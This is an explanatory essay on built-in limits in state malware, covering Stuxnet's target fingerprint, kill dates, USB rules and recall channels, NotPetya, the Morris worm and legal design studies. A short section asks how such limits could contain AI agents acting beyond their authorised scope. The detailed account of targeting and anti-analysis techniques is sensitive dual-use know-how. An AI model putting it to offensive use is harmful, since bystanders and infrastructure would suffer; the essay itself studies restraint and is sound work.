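# Built-in limits on state malware, how far it has spread beyond its targets, and whether such limits can hold AI agents

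## What a scope limit is and why states build them

Malware is software that someone runs on a computer against its owner's wishes. Criminals write most of it for money. Governments also use it, mostly for spying and occasionally for sabotage, and some government malware has built-in scope limits. A scope limit is any feature meant to restrict where a cyber tool spreads, what it affects, or how long it runs. Examples include a check that the machine is the intended one, a date after which the code stops, a cap on copying, and a command that removes the malware.

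Much of the public evidence on how such limits perform comes from two worms, Stuxnet and NotPetya. A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine without a person sending each copy. Stuxnet broke uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran by altering the small industrial computers that ran them. It also spread to computers in many other countries, where no one has documented physical damage. NotPetya struck Ukrainian businesses on 27 June 2017 through an update to a popular tax program and left the data on their machines unrecoverable. It then spread into the networks of multinational companies and did damage in dozens of countries.

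### Who stands behind the two worms

The evidence that the United States and Israel were behind Stuxnet comes mainly from unnamed officials. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (D'Ascanio, 2015), a teaching case in the Red Cross's online casebook, reprints much of a New York Times report of 1 June 2012, in which participants in the programme described a joint operation, code-named Olympic Games, that began under President Bush and continued under President Obama. The Washington Post published a separate account, also from officials, and Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012) carried extracts of both within days. But the New York Times also reported that the US government had never admitted using cyberweapons, and that the firms that analysed the code had reached no conclusion about who made it. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Stuxnet (2010)*,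 an entry in an online reference for lawyers, lists the suspected actor as unknown. Reports by two newspapers with sources inside government are good evidence, though well short of an admission. The evidence for the finer details is weaker. For example, one briefer told the president only that "we think" the Israelis had modified the code.

Governments have openly accused Russia of the NotPetya attack. In February 2018 a British minister blamed the Russian military, citing a National Cyber Security Centre assessment that it was "almost certainly" responsible (UK Foreign Office, *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*). The White House followed within hours, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). In October 2020 an American grand jury indicted six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence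 agency. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive* names four of them as developers of parts of NotPetya and notes that charges are only accusations. Russia denies all of it. Its embassy in London called the British claim "not backed by any evidence" (TASS, *Russian embassy calls UK Foreign Office’s accusations an attempt to demonize Russia*, 2018). The British statement did not include the intelligence behind its conclusion, but the later indictment named individual officers and described their alleged tasks.

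### How a cyber tool gets in, spreads and acts

An attack on a computer needs a vulnerability, access to that vulnerability, and a payload. *Technical and Operational Considerations in Cyberattack and Cyberexploitation*, a chapter of a US National Academies study of cyberattack policy, explains these by comparing the target to a filing cabinet. The vulnerability is a lock that an intruder can pick. Access is a way of getting to the cabinet, which is easier if it is in a Washington office than if it is aboard the International Space Station. The payload is what the intruder does once the cabinet is open, such as destroying or altering the papers.

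The vulnerability in a computer is often a software flaw, but it can also be a careless setting or an employee whom the attacker can trick. The attacker may gain access over the internet. If the machine has no outside connection, someone has to get close to it, such as a covert agent or a supplier who plants the tool before delivery. Spying and sabotage differ technically only in the payload, since the same access can be used to copy files or to wreck them. The victim of an intrusion therefore often cannot tell which is under way.

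Intruders can move through a network by hand, choosing each next machine, or use a worm to automate the work. From each machine it enters, a worm copies itself to others that share the same weakness, or to a USB stick that someone later plugs in elsewhere. The payload can act on arrival or wait for a date, an outside instruction, a certain pattern in network traffic, or some feature of its surroundings. Operators can also update the payload after delivery if the malware has a channel back to them, usually through a command-and-control server, a machine they use to send instructions or updates.

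How much restraint a tool needs depends heavily on how much its operators can see. People who enter a network and work inside it themselves normally know where they are and what they are doing, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) points out in *The Principle of Distinction*. If they see that a machine belongs to a hospital, they can leave it alone.

That method could not work at Natanz because an air gap, the absence of any connection to outside networks, cut the plant's control systems off from the internet. Someone had to carry the code in, perhaps without knowing it. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* judged that the most important computer, the one used to program the plant's controllers, was unlikely to have any route to the internet. These programmable logic controllers (PLCs) are small industrial computers that run machinery such as motors and valves. Stuxnet's developers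 therefore put everything needed for the sabotage into the worm itself and had copies inside the plant pass updates to one another.

The same reasoning applies to limits. If the operators can neither watch a tool nor reach it, its limits have to be built into the code, and its developers have to foresee where the code will end up. Self-copying makes that harder. Symantec's analysts thought the attackers may have needed it to find a suitable computer at all, and they saw infections outside the target organisation as a consequence.

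### Four things a limit can restrict

A limit on spread restricts which machines the tool reaches, for example by confining copying to a local network or capping the number of infections from one USB stick. Such a limit can work as designed and still fail to keep the tool on target. Minárik writes in *NotPetya (2017)* that the worm's makers intended it to spread only through internal networks, probably to keep it on target. But the internal networks of companies with offices in Ukraine extended around the world.

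A limit on effect restricts which infected machines the tool harms. The code typically compares each machine, or the equipment attached to it, with a stored description of the target, and runs the payload only if they match.

A limit on duration restricts how long the tool keeps installing, spreading or running. The simplest version is an expiry date, which stops the tool if it works but can be set years ahead. Fidler (2013), writing on Stuxnet and international law, reported that the worm began spreading in 2009 and was due to erase itself on a date in 2012. He took the expiry date as a sign that the operation was not planned to be brief.

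The last kind of limit is recall, the operators' ability to stop or remove a tool they have already released. They usually use a kill switch, a signal or condition that halts the tool, which other people can sometimes trigger too. A signal may never reach a tool behind an air gap, in which case the operators have to rely on the other three kinds of limit.

These limits can succeed or fail separately. Suppose a government writes a worm to stop one model of pump at one factory, but the worm escapes and copies itself to ten thousand office laptops in other countries. On each laptop it looks for the pump, finds nothing, and does nothing more. If the government meant to keep the worm inside the factory, its limit on spread has failed, but its limit on effect has held on every laptop. Conversely, a tool might never leave one company's network yet wipe every machine on it, including those the attacker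 wanted to spare.

So the number of infections is a poor measure of damage. An infected machine has the code on it, but the code may not have destroyed, altered or disabled anything. The National Academies chapter observes that an attacker might reasonably hold that no attack has taken place until the planted code does harm, while the computer's owner might just as reasonably date the attack from the planting. Even a harmless infection creates work, because someone has to find and remove it and cannot know at first that the payload will stay idle.

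Outsiders also struggle to tell whether a limit has failed, because spread is a failure only if the makers meant to prevent it, and the makers of state malware seldom publish their intentions. Participants quoted in the New York Times said that Stuxnet was never supposed to leave the machines at Natanz and that an error in the code let it out. Symantec's analysts, who had only the code and the infections to go by, thought the attackers may have accepted infections elsewhere as a necessary tradeoff, in which case the spread was not a failure.

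### Why states build limits in

Secrecy is the best documented motive for scope limits, although according to the National Academies it often matters far less in an attack than in spying. It mattered for Stuxnet because the operators meant to use it repeatedly. They could keep breaking centrifuges only as long as Iranian engineers blamed the failures on something else. One architect of the early attacks told the New York Times that the idea was for the Iranians to blame bad parts, bad engineering or incompetence. Unexplained damage at a factory in a third country would have led investigators to look for a cause. Limiting the damage inside the target also helped hide the attack. Centrifuges of this type often broke anyway, according to an assessment by the Institute for Science and International Security, which D'Ascanio also reprints. Moderate losses could therefore pass for bad luck, unlike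 the sudden destruction of the whole plant.

States also have reason to fear escalation, because malware that harms a bystander gives another government a motive to respond. In its statement on NotPetya, Britain named Ukrainian finance, energy and government as the primary targets, but complained that the worm's "indiscriminate design" had carried it to other European businesses and to Russian ones, and promised consequences for those responsible. Had the damage stayed in Ukraine, Britain would have had a weaker reason to get involved. Still, no publicly known response to NotPetya amounted to an open counterattack, so the case is better evidence of diplomatic harm than of a slide towards war. Limits also serve ordinary military planning. Perkovich and Levite write in *Understanding Cyber Conflict* that commanders need to be able to tailor a weapon's effects, both to avoid collateral damage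 and to trust that it will do what they want.

Two rules in the law of armed conflict give states another reason to build scope limits. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct their attacks at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack on a military objective if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

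Both rules affect how a worm is designed. The ICRC's examples of indiscriminate attacks include releasing self-copying malware into an open network when it exploits a flaw found in both civilian and military systems. They also include aiming a tool at a military objective when it will then spread without limit and can be expected to do disproportionate harm to civilians. To prevent this, the ICRC recommends technical measures such as kill switches and checks that keep the code from running unless the system precisely matches the target. According to the ICRC's *The Principle of Proportionality*, the calculation of civilian harm also includes foreseeable indirect effects, such as the failure of equipment that the targeted machine controls, and damage to the systems the attack passes through.

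These rules apply to attacks in an armed conflict, but covert sabotage often takes place outside one. The United States and Iran were not openly at war when Stuxnet broke the centrifuges, so it is disputed whether distinction and proportionality applied to it. D'Ascanio puts that question to law students and leaves it open, along with whether the operation breached the UN Charter. The argument that the rules applied to NotPetya is stronger, because there had been fighting in eastern Ukraine since 2014, but many of the companies it harmed were in countries at peace.

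Even within a war, states disagree about what counts as an attack. An attack is commonly understood as an operation that can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. The ICRC holds that disabling a computer is enough, while under a narrower reading, shutting down a bank's systems would not count as an attack if nothing physical broke. On either reading, an idle copy of a worm on a laptop is hard to call damage, so a state that cares about these rules has more reason to perfect its limits on effect than its limits on spread. The disagreements remain open, and in July 2026 the ICRC was still urging governments at the United Nations to strengthen their shared understanding of how the law applies to cyber operations, according to CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations* (2026).

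### What changes with an AI agent

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and choosing its own actions. For example, if someone asks an agent to find out whether outsiders can break into a company's payroll server, the agent chooses which machines to examine and which programs to run, then uses the results to choose its next step. It may write a new program if no existing one will do.

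Stuxnet also ran without supervision, but in a narrower sense, because people had written every action it could take before they released it. Even on a computer its developers had never imagined, it could only take one of those actions. When the operators wanted different behaviour, they wrote a new version. Outside analysts could therefore take the worm apart and describe its limits with some confidence, since its code contained both the check on the target and the sabotage that depended on it.

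Fixed code can still do harm, because it does what its programmers wrote, mistakes included. If they misjudge where a network ends, the worm will spread beyond it, potentially across the world. But fixed code has the same list of possible actions wherever it runs, while an agent's possible actions vary along with its surroundings. The agent's authorised scope, meaning the targets, actions and period that those in charge have approved, may reach it as a written instruction, which the model then has to apply to situations and methods that nobody listed beforehand. Those in charge can also put barriers around the agent, such as a network connection that leads only to approved machines, but they have to build them without knowing which methods the agent will try.

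An agent has one advantage over a worm, which the ICRC credits to human operators. It can examine its surroundings in some detail and take account of things that no stored description of the target would have covered. It can also work unsupervised, as Stuxnet had to behind an air gap, but then nobody is there to correct it if it misreads what it finds.

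## Design studies: what a tool needs in order to stay on target

Programmers were putting limits into malware long before Stuxnet. *A Control Measure Framework to Limit Collateral Damage and Propagation* (Raymond, Conti and colleagues, 2013) lists the controls in 18 well-known examples from 1982 to 2012. Three of its four authors worked for the US Military Academy or US Cyber Command, and the group wanted to know which of these techniques a military could use to keep a cyber weapon within the law of armed conflict.

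Malware has had a wide range of built-in limits. The Stoned virus of 1987 checked whether a floppy disk already carried a copy, because infecting it twice would have overwritten the disk's original start-up record. Michelangelo (1991) deleted data only on 6 March. Melissa (1999) mailed itself to at most 50 entries in a victim's address book. Code Red (2001) left a machine alone if it found a file called "notworm" on the main disk, and the first version of Conficker (2008) did not infect computers with a Ukrainian keyboard layout.

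Concern for bystanders probably explains few of these. The Storm Worm, for example, shut down inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer of the kind analysts use, to avoid being studied. But the technique works the same way whatever the motive, and a programmer who can make a worm avoid computers with Ukrainian keyboards can also make one that runs only on those computers.

### Passive, active and hybrid controls

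Raymond and colleagues sort controls by who or what makes the decision. A passive control relies entirely on rules written into the code in advance. The tool checks conditions such as the date or the attached equipment, and the rules determine what it does next. Stuxnet's check for particular industrial controllers was passive. A passive control needs no outside connection, but if a rule is wrong, the operators can't correct it on a machine they can't reach.

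An active control leaves the decision to an operator, who sends the tool a command or an update. The operators of Flame, a spying tool that Kaspersky Lab identified in 2012, could send a module that wiped it from an infected machine. Active control requires a working channel to the tool and an operator who understands what the tool has found.

A hybrid control combines an automated check with human judgment. The tool checks the machine's configuration, and the result determines whether it contacts its operators, who then decide what to do. The operators review only a few candidates and have a chance to catch the code's mistakes.

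Controls can examine many parts of a system, from the equipment plugged into it to the identity of its user:

| What the control concerns | Example | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Physical location | Someone leaves an infected USB stick in the target's car park | Active |
| Attached hardware | The code reads the serial numbers of connected devices | Passive |
| Network adapter | The code looks for the manufacturer that the target is known to use | Passive |
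| Network address | The code compares the address with the target organisation's range | Passive |
| Industrial protocols | The code looks for message formats that utility control centres use | Passive |
| Software and settings | The code checks the operating system, host name, language or date | Passive |
| User identity | The code looks for a particular user ID or email address | Passive |
| User identity | The tool reports the user's identity to a controller | Active |
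| Command | An operator starts, stops or redirects the tool | Active |

The labels "active" and "passive" don't always fit. Raymond and colleagues class a cap on the number of copies as active, but a counter inside the code needs no operator, so it is passive by their own definition. Some checks are also more reliable than others. A device's serial number is close to unique, but a public network address identifies a machine only weakly because many machines can share one.

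To prevent unintended infections, Raymond and colleagues suggest sending the malware in an email aimed at one person instead of having it copy itself. But such emails can arouse suspicion, and they usually fail unless someone opens a file or clicks a link. To stop the payload from running on the wrong machine, they suggest waiting for an operator's command or using triggers based on detailed reconnaissance. But anyone who takes the code apart can read the target's description in a precise trigger. If analysts had found Stuxnet before it broke any centrifuges, Iran might have guessed what it was for and tightened its defences. Developers can avoid revealing the target by encrypting the payload with a key derived from the target machine, as the developers of the spying tool Gauss did.

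Raymond and colleagues conclude that developers can confine cyber weapons to specific systems and organisations, "greatly reducing undesired collateral effects". Their survey is good evidence that the controls are feasible, since programmers had already built most of them. It is much weaker evidence of how well the controls work, because it mainly records which ones each piece of malware contained and seldom how they performed. In one of the few cases where the researchers do report how a control performed, it failed.

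### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris released his worm in November 1988. As Lin explains in *Governance of Information Technology and Cyber Weapons*, the worm could infect only two families of computer, and Morris meant it to infect each machine only once. It checked each machine for an existing copy and was supposed to move on if it found one.

Morris worried that administrators would program their machines to answer yes falsely. According to the court documents that eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* draws on, he therefore had the worm copy itself every seventh time a machine answered yes.

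One in seven was far too often. If other copies of the worm contact an infected machine 70 more times, about ten of those contacts will add another copy, and each new copy will start contacting machines itself. The check slowed this build-up but didn't stop it. Surplus copies also kept guessing passwords for a while before they shut down, which added to the load.

Machines crashed under the strain. According to Lin, the worm infected around 6,000 systems, about 10 percent of those connected to the internet at the time. He attributes the repeated copying to an error in the program, but the one-in-seven rule worked as Morris had written it. Morris had misjudged how fast the worm would spread, and Raymond and colleagues add that he had not tested it fully.

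Morris had also weakened the limit on purpose, to stop defenders from exploiting it. A state faces the same temptation. If a tool spares every machine that carries a certain marker, the target's administrators can add it to their own machines. Making the marker less effective protects the operation but also leaves bystanders less protected.

### Two conditions for discriminate use

In *Limiting the undesired impact of cyber weapons* (Journal of Cybersecurity, 2017), Bellovin, Landau and Lin set two technical conditions for a tool to comply with the legal ban on inherently indiscriminate weapons. The attacker must be able to direct the tool at explicitly designated targets, and the tool, when so directed, must minimise significant negative effects on everyone else.

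To meet the targeting condition, the attacker needs a description that fits only the target. A network address may bring the tool to the right place, but the tool still has to check its surroundings before releasing the payload. Ideally, the attacker knows the serial numbers of the target's components and the code can read them.

The 2016 draft of the harm condition did not include the word "significant". Without it, clean-up costs alone might breach the condition. Rowe, in *Distinctive Ethical Challenges of Cyberweapons*, estimated the collateral damage from the Stuxnet attacks at $2.9 million. The condition also covers disruption caused by the copying itself. Bellovin and colleagues judge that the Morris worm would have failed on this point, while Stuxnet would pass easily.

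As evidence that targeting is possible, they cite the attacks on Estonia in 2007, Georgia in 2008, the Iranian centrifuges and Sony, none of which did significant damage beyond the intended target. These examples support built-in limits less than they appear to, because only Stuxnet, the malware used against the centrifuges, had to distinguish its target from other machines without human help. In Estonia and Georgia, the attackers flooded chosen sites and links with traffic. At Sony, people explored the network for months and picked out what to destroy.

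A better second example, which they mention only briefly, is Shamoon, which wiped disks at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012. It spread through shared network drives, which kept it inside the company. But nothing comparable limited it within the company, and it wiped around 30,000 computers by Lin's count.

### Hitting the right machine and harming the wrong people

An accurately targeted tool can still harm bystanders. Bellovin and colleagues explain why with two diagrams of connected systems. In one, the attacker must pass through system J or K to damage system I. A well-designed tool can do this without harming J or K.

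In the other diagram, systems A and B both rely on I, so an attacker who damages I to disable A will also disable B. A better target check would not help, because the tool has already found the right machine. For example, an attacker might destroy a mail server to cut off a foreign ministry, then learn that the health ministry used the same server. In an armed conflict, the rule of proportionality requires attackers to weigh the harm they expect to B, but they cannot do this if they don't know that B relies on I.

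Partial damage can be worse for bystanders than destruction. If I disappears, the systems that rely on it may detect the lost connection and switch to a backup. But if I keeps running and sends late or corrupted data, they may act on that data. A commander who chooses the milder attack out of restraint could therefore cause more harm.

To avoid this kind of damage, the attacker has to know what depends on the target, which is often hard to find out. A propaganda server may run on hardware that a commercial data centre also rents to unrelated customers. The attacker may have to break in before the attack to see what else runs on it. Monitoring the neighbouring systems during the attack can help, but only if the attacker already knows which connections to watch.

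A tool that works alone has to gather some of this intelligence itself. Bellovin and colleagues compare it to a guided bomb whose camera steers it and could also detect children near the target. Stuxnet gathered some when it checked the equipment around it. Dependencies are harder to detect because they may not be visible from the infected machine. The code can read a controller's model number but may find no sign that a hospital relies on the same power supply.

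Bystanders could identify themselves instead. Bellovin and colleagues consider having hospitals and other protected institutions publish their network addresses, or keep a special file on their machines that cyber weapons would look for. They see serious problems with this. A military could put the file on its own computers, and searching for the file might expose the tool. If a tool found the file on a machine that perfectly matched its target, its developers would need to have decided in advance which should take precedence.

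### How much protection several checks give

Developers can reduce the risk of a false match by requiring several features at once. The following example is illustrative, and its numbers do not come from any real tool. Suppose a worm infects 100,000 machines outside its target and runs its payload only where it finds three features. Each feature occurs on 1 machine in 100, and having one makes a machine no more or less likely to have the others. The expected number of false matches is:

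100,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 0.1

Ten such releases would produce about one false match in total. A single release would have a little under a 10 percent chance of producing at least one. With only two of the checks, the expected number of false matches would be ten.

The result depends heavily on the features being independent, and in practice they often aren't. A factory that buys a certain controller is likely to buy its programming software and compatible motor drives too. Suppose half the machines with the first feature also have the second, and half of those have the third. The expected number is then 100,000 × 1/100 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 250. If the three features always occur together, it is 1,000, because the second and third checks don't exclude any more machines.

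The infected machines may also differ from computers in general. A worm that travels on engineers' USB sticks will tend to reach other engineers, whose computers resemble the target more than the average office laptop does. A feature found on 1 computer in 100 worldwide might be on 1 in 5 of the machines the worm reaches.

Wrong intelligence can make the calculation wrong in either direction. If the attackers think a setting is unique to the target when it is really the manufacturer's default, checking for it excludes almost no other machines. If they record the target's configuration incorrectly, or its owners change it, the tool may do nothing even when it reaches the target. Raymond and colleagues write that control over malware is "only as good as the intelligence informing its development". Even with perfect intelligence, the calculation covers only payloads that run on the wrong machine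 and leaves out people who depend on the targeted one.

### Reuse by other people

A tool can stay on target and still lead to harm elsewhere if someone else learns from it. Bellovin and colleagues treat this as a second route to unintended damage. Unlike a bomb, a cyber weapon may survive its use, and the victim may be able to recover it.

Others can reuse a tool in three ways. They may learn from it only that an idea works. Few people thought a USB stick could carry an attack across an air gap in practice until Stuxnet did it. They may copy its techniques into a tool of their own, as seems to have happened with IRONGATE, malware for industrial systems that resembles Stuxnet but evidently came from a different group. Or they may reverse-engineer the finished program to work out how it operates. In all three cases, they have no reason to keep the original limits.

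Attackers can make reuse harder by encrypting the payload, or by having the part that breaks in delete itself once it has fetched the rest. They can also disclose the vulnerability after the operation so that potential victims can patch their systems. But many never install the patch, and criminals can study it to find the flaw.

In July 2016 Dave Aitel, a specialist in offensive computer security, sharply criticized the draft in *A Peer Review of the Latest Bellovin Paper on Cyber Weapons*. He said history did not support the fear of reuse, asking, "Has there been another Stuxnet, repurposed from the original code?" He argued that cyber tools are whole systems that nobody can easily pick up and use. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security policy, raised the possibility of copycats but also suggested that such concerns might be exaggerated.

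Within a year, NotPetya spread partly by using EternalBlue, an attack tool that reportedly leaked from the US National Security Agency. This was not the kind of case Aitel had asked for, because the leak supplied only a component for breaking in, and nobody had to recover it from a victim's machine. Aitel may have been right that complete weapons are seldom reused, but reusing one component still contributed to serious damage.

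He also asked why anyone should worry about reuse if precise cyber weapons are so hard to build. The precision is what makes them hard to build, and someone who doesn't care whom they hit can skip the reconnaissance and the target checks.

His complaint about definitions is partly justified. Both the draft and the published version use "cyber weapon" for tools that steal data and tools that destroy things, although the published version calls the first use exploitation and the second attack. This makes it unclear what the harm condition requires of a spying tool that copies a bystander's files and breaks nothing. Raymond and colleagues do count exposed data as collateral harm.

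Aitel also objected that an attacker may be able to define a target group without knowing who belongs to it. For example, an attacker who wants to reach everyone who visits a certain website cannot know beforehand how many people that is, or who and where they are. Bellovin and colleagues have no good answer to this, since their method relies on a detailed description prepared in advance. Aitel also pointed out that network addresses change hands and serve several users at once. Bellovin and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and their answer is to have the tool check its surroundings after it arrives.

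The version of the review on Aitel's blog, CyberSecPolitics' *A review of Bellovin/Landau/Lin's paper on Cyber Weapons* (2016), adds that states planting backdoors, or hidden ways into a system, should where possible build them so that nobody else can use them. Neither of the two conditions covers who can use the access.

### Reviewing a design before release

Kaminska, Broeders and Cristiano (2021), in *Limiting Viral Spread*, build on Bellovin and colleagues' work and propose that states review every automated operation before launching it, even in peacetime. They argue that the design of a tool that runs by itself largely determines its use, so reviewers should inspect the design. Their main test is whether the code has any means of telling its target from other systems before it releases the payload. They find that Stuxnet had one and NotPetya did not.

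Under their proposal, a state would be at fault for indiscriminate harm even if it resulted from a coding error or an unforeseen interaction between systems. A reviewer would therefore have to judge whether each check was present and likely to work. The Morris worm checked for existing copies but made an exception one time in seven, and a reviewer would have had to work out what that exception would do on a live network to see the danger.

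## Code analysis: the limits written into Stuxnet

Stuxnet installed itself on computers without checking anything about its target, but it ran many checks before it sabotaged a machine. Three Symantec analysts established this by reverse-engineering the code. Their February 2011 dossier mainly covers the variant built in March 2010, so most of the limits described here come from that variant.

### Checks before installation

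The worm first checked the version of Windows. It exited on any 64-bit computer and on any release outside a list of seven, from Windows 2000 to Windows Server 2008 R2. The list was probably there for compatibility, because it does little to distinguish computers in a uranium plant from those in an office. The worm then obtained administrator rights if it lacked them, checked for antivirus products, and stopped if it found one it could not bypass.

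Next the installer read one value in the Windows registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings, and exited if the value was 19790509. Symantec thought this was either an infection marker or a "do not infect" marker. In his October 2010 essay *Stuxnet*, Schneier took it for a signal to later copies that the machine already had the worm. The way Stuxnet updated itself is evidence against that reading. When a newer copy arrived in an infected project file, it updated the older copy by running this same installer, so a marker on every infected machine would have blocked the update. A marker on machines the developers wanted to spare, perhaps their own, would not have blocked it.

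The installer then compared the computer's date with a stored date, 24 June 2012, and exited if the stored date had passed. It checked again partway through the installation. Both checks relied on the computer's own clock, so after 2012 the worm could still have infected a machine whose clock was years behind.

None of these checks looked for Siemens software or any other sign of an industrial plant. Schneier asked why the worm did not erase itself outside the target network. Judging by Symantec's account, the installer did not test whether it was in that network.

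### What stopped on the expiry date

According to Symantec's dossier, Stuxnet would not install itself on a new computer or copy itself to a USB drive after 24 June 2012. Securelist's *The Day The Stuxnet Died*, an article by Kaspersky researchers, likewise presents the date as the day the worm stopped infecting USB sticks. Schneier and Fidler both wrote that the worm would also delete itself on that date, but the dossier does not link the date to the removal of existing copies. Symantec also mentions no end date in the code that ran on the controllers, so an infected controller would apparently have kept repeating the sabotage until someone intervened.

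Some ways of spreading had their own end dates. The worm stopped using a flaw in the Windows print service on 1 June 2011. It could use another, older Windows flaw until 1 January 2030, but only on computers whose antivirus definitions dated from before 2009. A copy that arrived through the older flaw after June 2012 should have exited when its installer checked the date. At worst, old infections would have kept trying to infect other computers for years without getting a new copy to install.

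The developers kept these dates in a block of settings, separate from the main program. The network methods had their own entries, with a latest date, a number of days, and switches for individual checks. The operators could so loosen or tighten a limit in a new release without rewriting the worm.

### The rules for USB drives

When someone plugged in a USB drive, the worm copied itself to the drive only if the computer's infection was less than 21 days old and the drive had at least three files and 5 megabytes of free space. It also skipped any drive it had just infected. If the drive had already infected three computers, the worm deleted its files from it.

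Neither rule capped the total number of infections. Suppose each infected computer passes the worm to one drive, and each drive infects three more computers before the worm deletes itself from the drive. Even with both rules working, the tenth round alone would bring 3¹⁰, or 59,049, new infections. A shared computer could infect several drives within its 21 days, and each newly infected computer appears to have started its own 21-day period. The worm also spread over local networks, where the USB rules did not apply.

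### Finding the right controller

The checks on the target began once the worm was on a Windows computer with Siemens's Step 7, the software that engineers use to program Siemens controllers. Stuxnet replaced the file through which Step 7 talks to a controller. It could then read the controller's configuration, add its own code, and hide that code from anyone who looked. Every 15 minutes it tried to find a controller that matched this description:

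| Feature | What the code required |
|---|---|
| Controller model | Siemens 6ES7-315-2 |
| Communications module | CP 342-5, which connects the controller to Profibus, an industrial network |
| Make of attached device | Frequency converters with the identification number 7050h (Fararo Paya, Tehran) or 9500h (Vacon, Finland) |
| Number of such devices | At least 33, counting both makes together |
| Operating frequency, checked after infection | 807 to 1,210 hertz |

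A frequency converter controls the speed of a motor. Water systems, ventilation and gas pipelines all use them, so their presence alone would have done little to identify the target. Requiring at least 33 converters ruled out many of these sites. The attack code was written for 31 converters on each Profibus network, so even one full network would not have met the requirement. If a controller passed its checks, the worm installed one of two nearly identical attack programs, depending on which manufacturer had supplied more of the converters.

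The infected controller then watched the converters before it did anything to them. Once a minute it counted the readings that fitted the expected frequencies, up to 60 at a time, and added them to a running total. The total started at 1,187,136 and had to reach 2,299,104. At the full rate this took:

(2,299,104 − 1,187,136) ÷ 60 = 18,533 minutes, or about 13 days

After another two hours, the controller raised the frequency to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes and then let the plant run normally. The total restarted from zero, so the next wait was about 27 days. Over 50 minutes, the second attack dropped the frequency to 2 hertz and then raised it to 1,064. The two attacks then alternated.

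The worm checked the motors' frequency only after it had altered the controller. A factory with 40 Vacon converters on slower motors would have passed the configuration checks and received the malicious code, which would then have stayed inactive because the motors never reached the required frequency. No motor would have changed speed, so the limit on effect would have held, but the owner would still have had a tampered controller.

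The waiting period was also weakened because only one controller had to complete it. When that controller finished its wait, the infected Windows computer signaled the other infected controllers on the same network to start immediately. Each had passed the configuration checks but could start without completing its own observation period.

### The second payload

Stuxnet also carried code for a larger Siemens controller, the S7-417, but Symantec found that this code never ran because part of it was missing. It was written for six groups of 164 devices, which Symantec suggested could be cascades, or linked groups, of centrifuges. It required every group to have been active for at least three days, and either one group for more than 35 days or all of them for more than 297 days in total. Raymond and colleagues describe the devices as frequency converters, though Symantec calls them only "peripherals",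 and list this payload beside the first as if both worked.

The worm's limits did not fully cover this unfinished payload. Stuxnet searched the smaller controller's configuration for particular values before infecting it, but it did not do this for the S7-417. According to the detailed parts of Symantec's account, an engineer who updated the program on an S7-417 from an infected computer would also have copied the idle attack code to it and changed some of its configuration. If the controller had a data block with the number that Stuxnet used, the worm could have accidentally altered three bytes of that block and disrupted the controller, even at a site that was not its target. Symantec reports no case of this, and its account is not entirely consistent, since it says elsewhere that the worm never purposefully copied this code to a controller.

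A complete version of the same payload turned up later in an older release, which someone had submitted to a malware-scanning service in November 2007. *Stuxnet 0.5*, a 2013 Symantec study by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, analysed that release. That version attacked valves instead of motors, and its fingerprint was far more detailed than the one in the table.

Engineers label each device in a Step 7 project, and version 0.5 accepted only labels that fitted a fixed pattern. The label PV-A21-8-160, for example, would denote a valve in module A21, cascade 8, belonging to centrifuge 160. The module had to be one of A21 to A28, which include the names A24, A26 and A28 used in public descriptions of Natanz. The code allowed for 18 cascades per module and 15 stages per cascade. Each stage had a set number of centrifuges, rising from 2 at one end to 24 near the middle and falling to 4 at the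 other, for a total of 164 per cascade.

The code scored each cascade on how well its equipment matched the intended target and kept the six with the highest scores. It repeated this selection whenever an engineer loaded a new program, in case the plant had changed. After choosing the cascades, it waited for the enrichment process to settle, which could take about 30 days. It checked that the valves had stopped changing, that most pressures were normal, and that between three and seven of certain valves had opened in the previous two days. These conditions had to be met before it closed valves on most of the centrifuges so that gas flowed in and pressure built up.

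Few if any other plants could have matched all of this by chance. McDonald and colleagues could not establish whether the attack ever worked, so the evidence for this fingerprint comes only from its design.

### How far the operators could call it back

Stuxnet contained a removal routine that deleted the false Step 7 file, the worm's two drivers and three data files, one of which held the settings. Symantec does not describe what would have triggered the routine. These files were all on the Windows computer, and a controller keeps running its program after the computer is disconnected. The routine might therefore have left the malicious code running on a controller that Stuxnet had already reached.

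The operators had an effective way to recall the worm from computers with an internet connection. Each of these computers contacted one of two command-and-control servers, in Malaysia and Denmark, whose addresses looked like those of football websites. It reported its name, its network, its version of Windows and whether it had the Siemens software. The server could send back any program for the computer to run. The operators could therefore have picked out the computers without Siemens software and sent them a program to remove the worm.

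Symantec saw no sign that the operators sent any program. But it began monitoring the traffic only on 20 July 2010, after the worm had become public, so this is weak evidence about the preceding year. Soon afterwards, defenders redirected both addresses, which cut the operators off from every copy that relied on those addresses.

Because of the air gap at Natanz, Stuxnet's operators had to rely on copies updating one another. When two infected computers connected over a local network, they compared versions, and the newer copy replaced the older. Infected Step 7 project files could also carry updates. Someone only had to bring in one new copy, for instance on a USB drive, for the update to spread to the other infected machines.

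This let the operators change the worm slowly but gave them no dependable way to stop it. They had to wait for something to carry the update, and on a cut-off network they could not confirm that it had arrived. Unlike an ordinary update, an instruction to delete the worm would also leave the computer unable to pass that instruction on, and an older copy nearby might infect it again. The developers could have written a version that spread for some weeks before deleting itself and left the 19790509 marker behind, but no analyst has reported one. McDonald and colleagues write that the earliest release offered no fine-grained control either.

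### The later versions spread in more ways

| Version | Date | Ways to spread | Stops infecting | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | In circulation by November 2007 | Step 7 project files | 4 July 2009 | Closes valves |
| 1.001 | Built 22 June 2009 | Project files, USB drives, shared network folders, two Windows flaws, Siemens database servers | 24 June 2012 | Changes motor speed |
| 1.100 | Built 1 March 2010 | As before, with a more effective method for USB drives | 24 June 2012 | Changes motor speed |
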